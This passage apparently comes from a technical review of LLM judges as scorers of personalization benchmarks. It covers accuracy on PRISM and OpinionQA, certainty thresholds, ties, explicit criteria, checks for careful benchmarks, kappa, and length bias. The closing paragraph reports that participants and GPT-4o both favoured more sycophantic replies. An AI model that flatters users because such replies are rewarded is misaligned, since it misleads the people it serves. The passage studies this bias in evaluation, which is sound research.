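The gains in the *PERSONAJUDGE* rows are the largest, but they come from one of the best of 64 settings. Averaged over all 64, they were 1.4 points for helpfulness and 2.8 for harmlessness. Part of the gain comes from personalization, because an annotator's own examples worked 3 to 4 points better than another annotator's. Even so, the judge did not significantly outperform a rule that always guesses the annotator's most common label.

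He and colleagues also looked at the items, about a fifth of the total, on which an annotator disagreed with the majority. The judge's label matched the annotator's on 36% to 37% of these items. He and colleagues correctly argue that no prediction based on the group could do this, since the majority label is by definition wrong on all of them, but picking one of the three labels at random would be right 33% of the time.

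GPT-4o's individual errors in *PRISM-X* largely canceled out in its overall scores for the four models, which correlated at 0.99 with people's scores. However, a high correlation is not hard to reach with only four models, and GPT-4o swapped the top two. In a harder version, GPT-4o played the participant and held its own conversations before ranking the models. It picked the participant's favorite only 32% of the time but got the overall order right. Such a judge may be able to tell which model a population likes but still predict individual preferences poorly, and a test of personalization depends on individual preferences.

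Real users of tools that write personalized research reports have been just as hard to predict. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges had to predict which outputs users disliked. None did better than always guessing "liked", which would be right two thirds of the time because each disliked output came with two liked ones.

All the judges in the table are older than today's strongest models, which may infer more from the same information. The crowdworkers' results suggest that there isn't much to infer from a thin profile, but a better judge could probably learn more from someone's past choices and explanations.

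### Letting the judge abstain

One remedy is to ignore judgments that the judge is unsure about. Dong and colleagues asked each judge to rate its certainty from 1 to 100. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right on 108 of the 120 pairs (90%) for which it rated its certainty 80 or higher, and on 70% of the other 871. On OpinionQA, it was right on 80% of the 480 questions that met the same threshold and on 60% of the other 2,535.

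The threshold raises accuracy a lot, but it discards 88% of the PRISM pairs, and those that remain may be the wrong ones for testing personalization. When given only the person's religion, GPT-4 was still highly certain about 92 PRISM pairs and right on 81 of them. Its certainty there mostly identified pairs in which one response was obviously better. The OpinionQA result is more encouraging. When GPT-4 was given only the person's religion, the number of high-certainty judgments fell from 480 to 10, so its certainty did depend on how much information the profile contained.

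The same certainty threshold doesn't work for every judge. Llama 3 70B reported a certainty of at least 80 on three quarters of PRISM pairs and was right on 75% of those. On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5 was no more accurate when it reported high certainty than when it didn't.

Offering a tie as a third option worked less well, because the judges rarely chose it. On the reactions to news articles, GPT-4's agreement fell from 59% to 42% when ties were allowed. But people often use such an option, and the *PERSONAJUDGE* annotators chose "neutral" on 31% of helpfulness items and 44% of harmlessness items. For helpfulness, the annotators who chose it most were by far the hardest to predict. A benchmark that drops ties is therefore easier than the task it is meant to represent. To deal with this, He and colleagues first asked the judge whether the person would have any preference, and then which response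 the person would prefer.

### Explicit criteria are easier to judge

A judge could match human raters on nearly every pair in Personalized RewardBench because it was given each user's preferences and did not have to infer them from a profile. For example, a judge comparing two answers about pensions can infer little from a profile of a 52-year-old bus driver who enjoys gardening about whether this person wants a short answer or a thorough one. If it is given the requirements of fewer than 100 words and no jargon, it only has to check the two answers against them.

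High agreement of this kind shows only that the judge applied the criteria correctly. The criteria may still be wrong, especially if a model generated them, as in the Multifaceted test set. The judge may also overlook anything the criteria leave out.

### Checks for a careful benchmark

Developers can't ask thousands of people about every version of a model, so they will keep using automatic scorers. The following checks would catch most of the problems above.

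- Score the final responses with reward models that played no part in training, and read some of the responses on which the old and new scorers disagree. A test of harmlessness should also include harmless questions.
- Use more than one judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, Luo and colleagues found that MATO on Llama 3.1 8B met all four preferences in 73% of responses, compared with 66% for simply listing the preferences in the prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, both figures were 42%.
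- Change the order of the responses. When GPT-4o ranked the conversations that it had held itself in *PRISM-X*, it put the first one on top 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. People chose the first 24% of the time and the last 29%. A random order stops this bias from favoring one model, but the individual judgments are still unreliable.
- Repeat the test without the user's information, with another user's information, and with a rule that always guesses the person's usual answer. A personalized judge should beat all three.
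- Check that rewording alone doesn't change the result. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) rewrote prompts to suit users such as beginners and researchers, and also paraphrased them neutrally. The personalized versions often changed which model the judges preferred, while the neutral ones mostly didn't.
- Control for length and style, and compare a sample of the scores with the choices of the people concerned.

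Agreement between judges needs some care too. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two judges can agree often and still have a low kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose they agree on 85% of comparisons. If each prefers model X half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If each prefers X 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.17. *From Feelings to Metrics* warns about this effect and reports both raw agreement and kappa.

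Length can distort human choices as well as automatic scores. In *PRISM-X*, each additional 100 characters in a model's first reply multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. First replies averaged about 355 characters for the two fine-tuned models (individual and pooled), 306 for the original model and 262 for the original model prompted with a user description. After Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the individually tuned model kept a significant lead over the original, but the pooled model's lead shrank much more. The prompted model no longer did significantly worse than the original in participants' choices and rankings, so its shorter replies may explain much of its apparent failure at personalization.

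People and judges can also share a bias. At equal length, participants gave higher ratings to replies that another language model, GPT-5.4, had scored as more sycophantic, and GPT-4o's rankings favored sycophancy about as strongly as people's did. Detecting a shared bias takes a separate measure of sycophancy, or a study that follows people long enough to see whether the flattering answers served them well, because comparing a judge with human choices can't reveal it.
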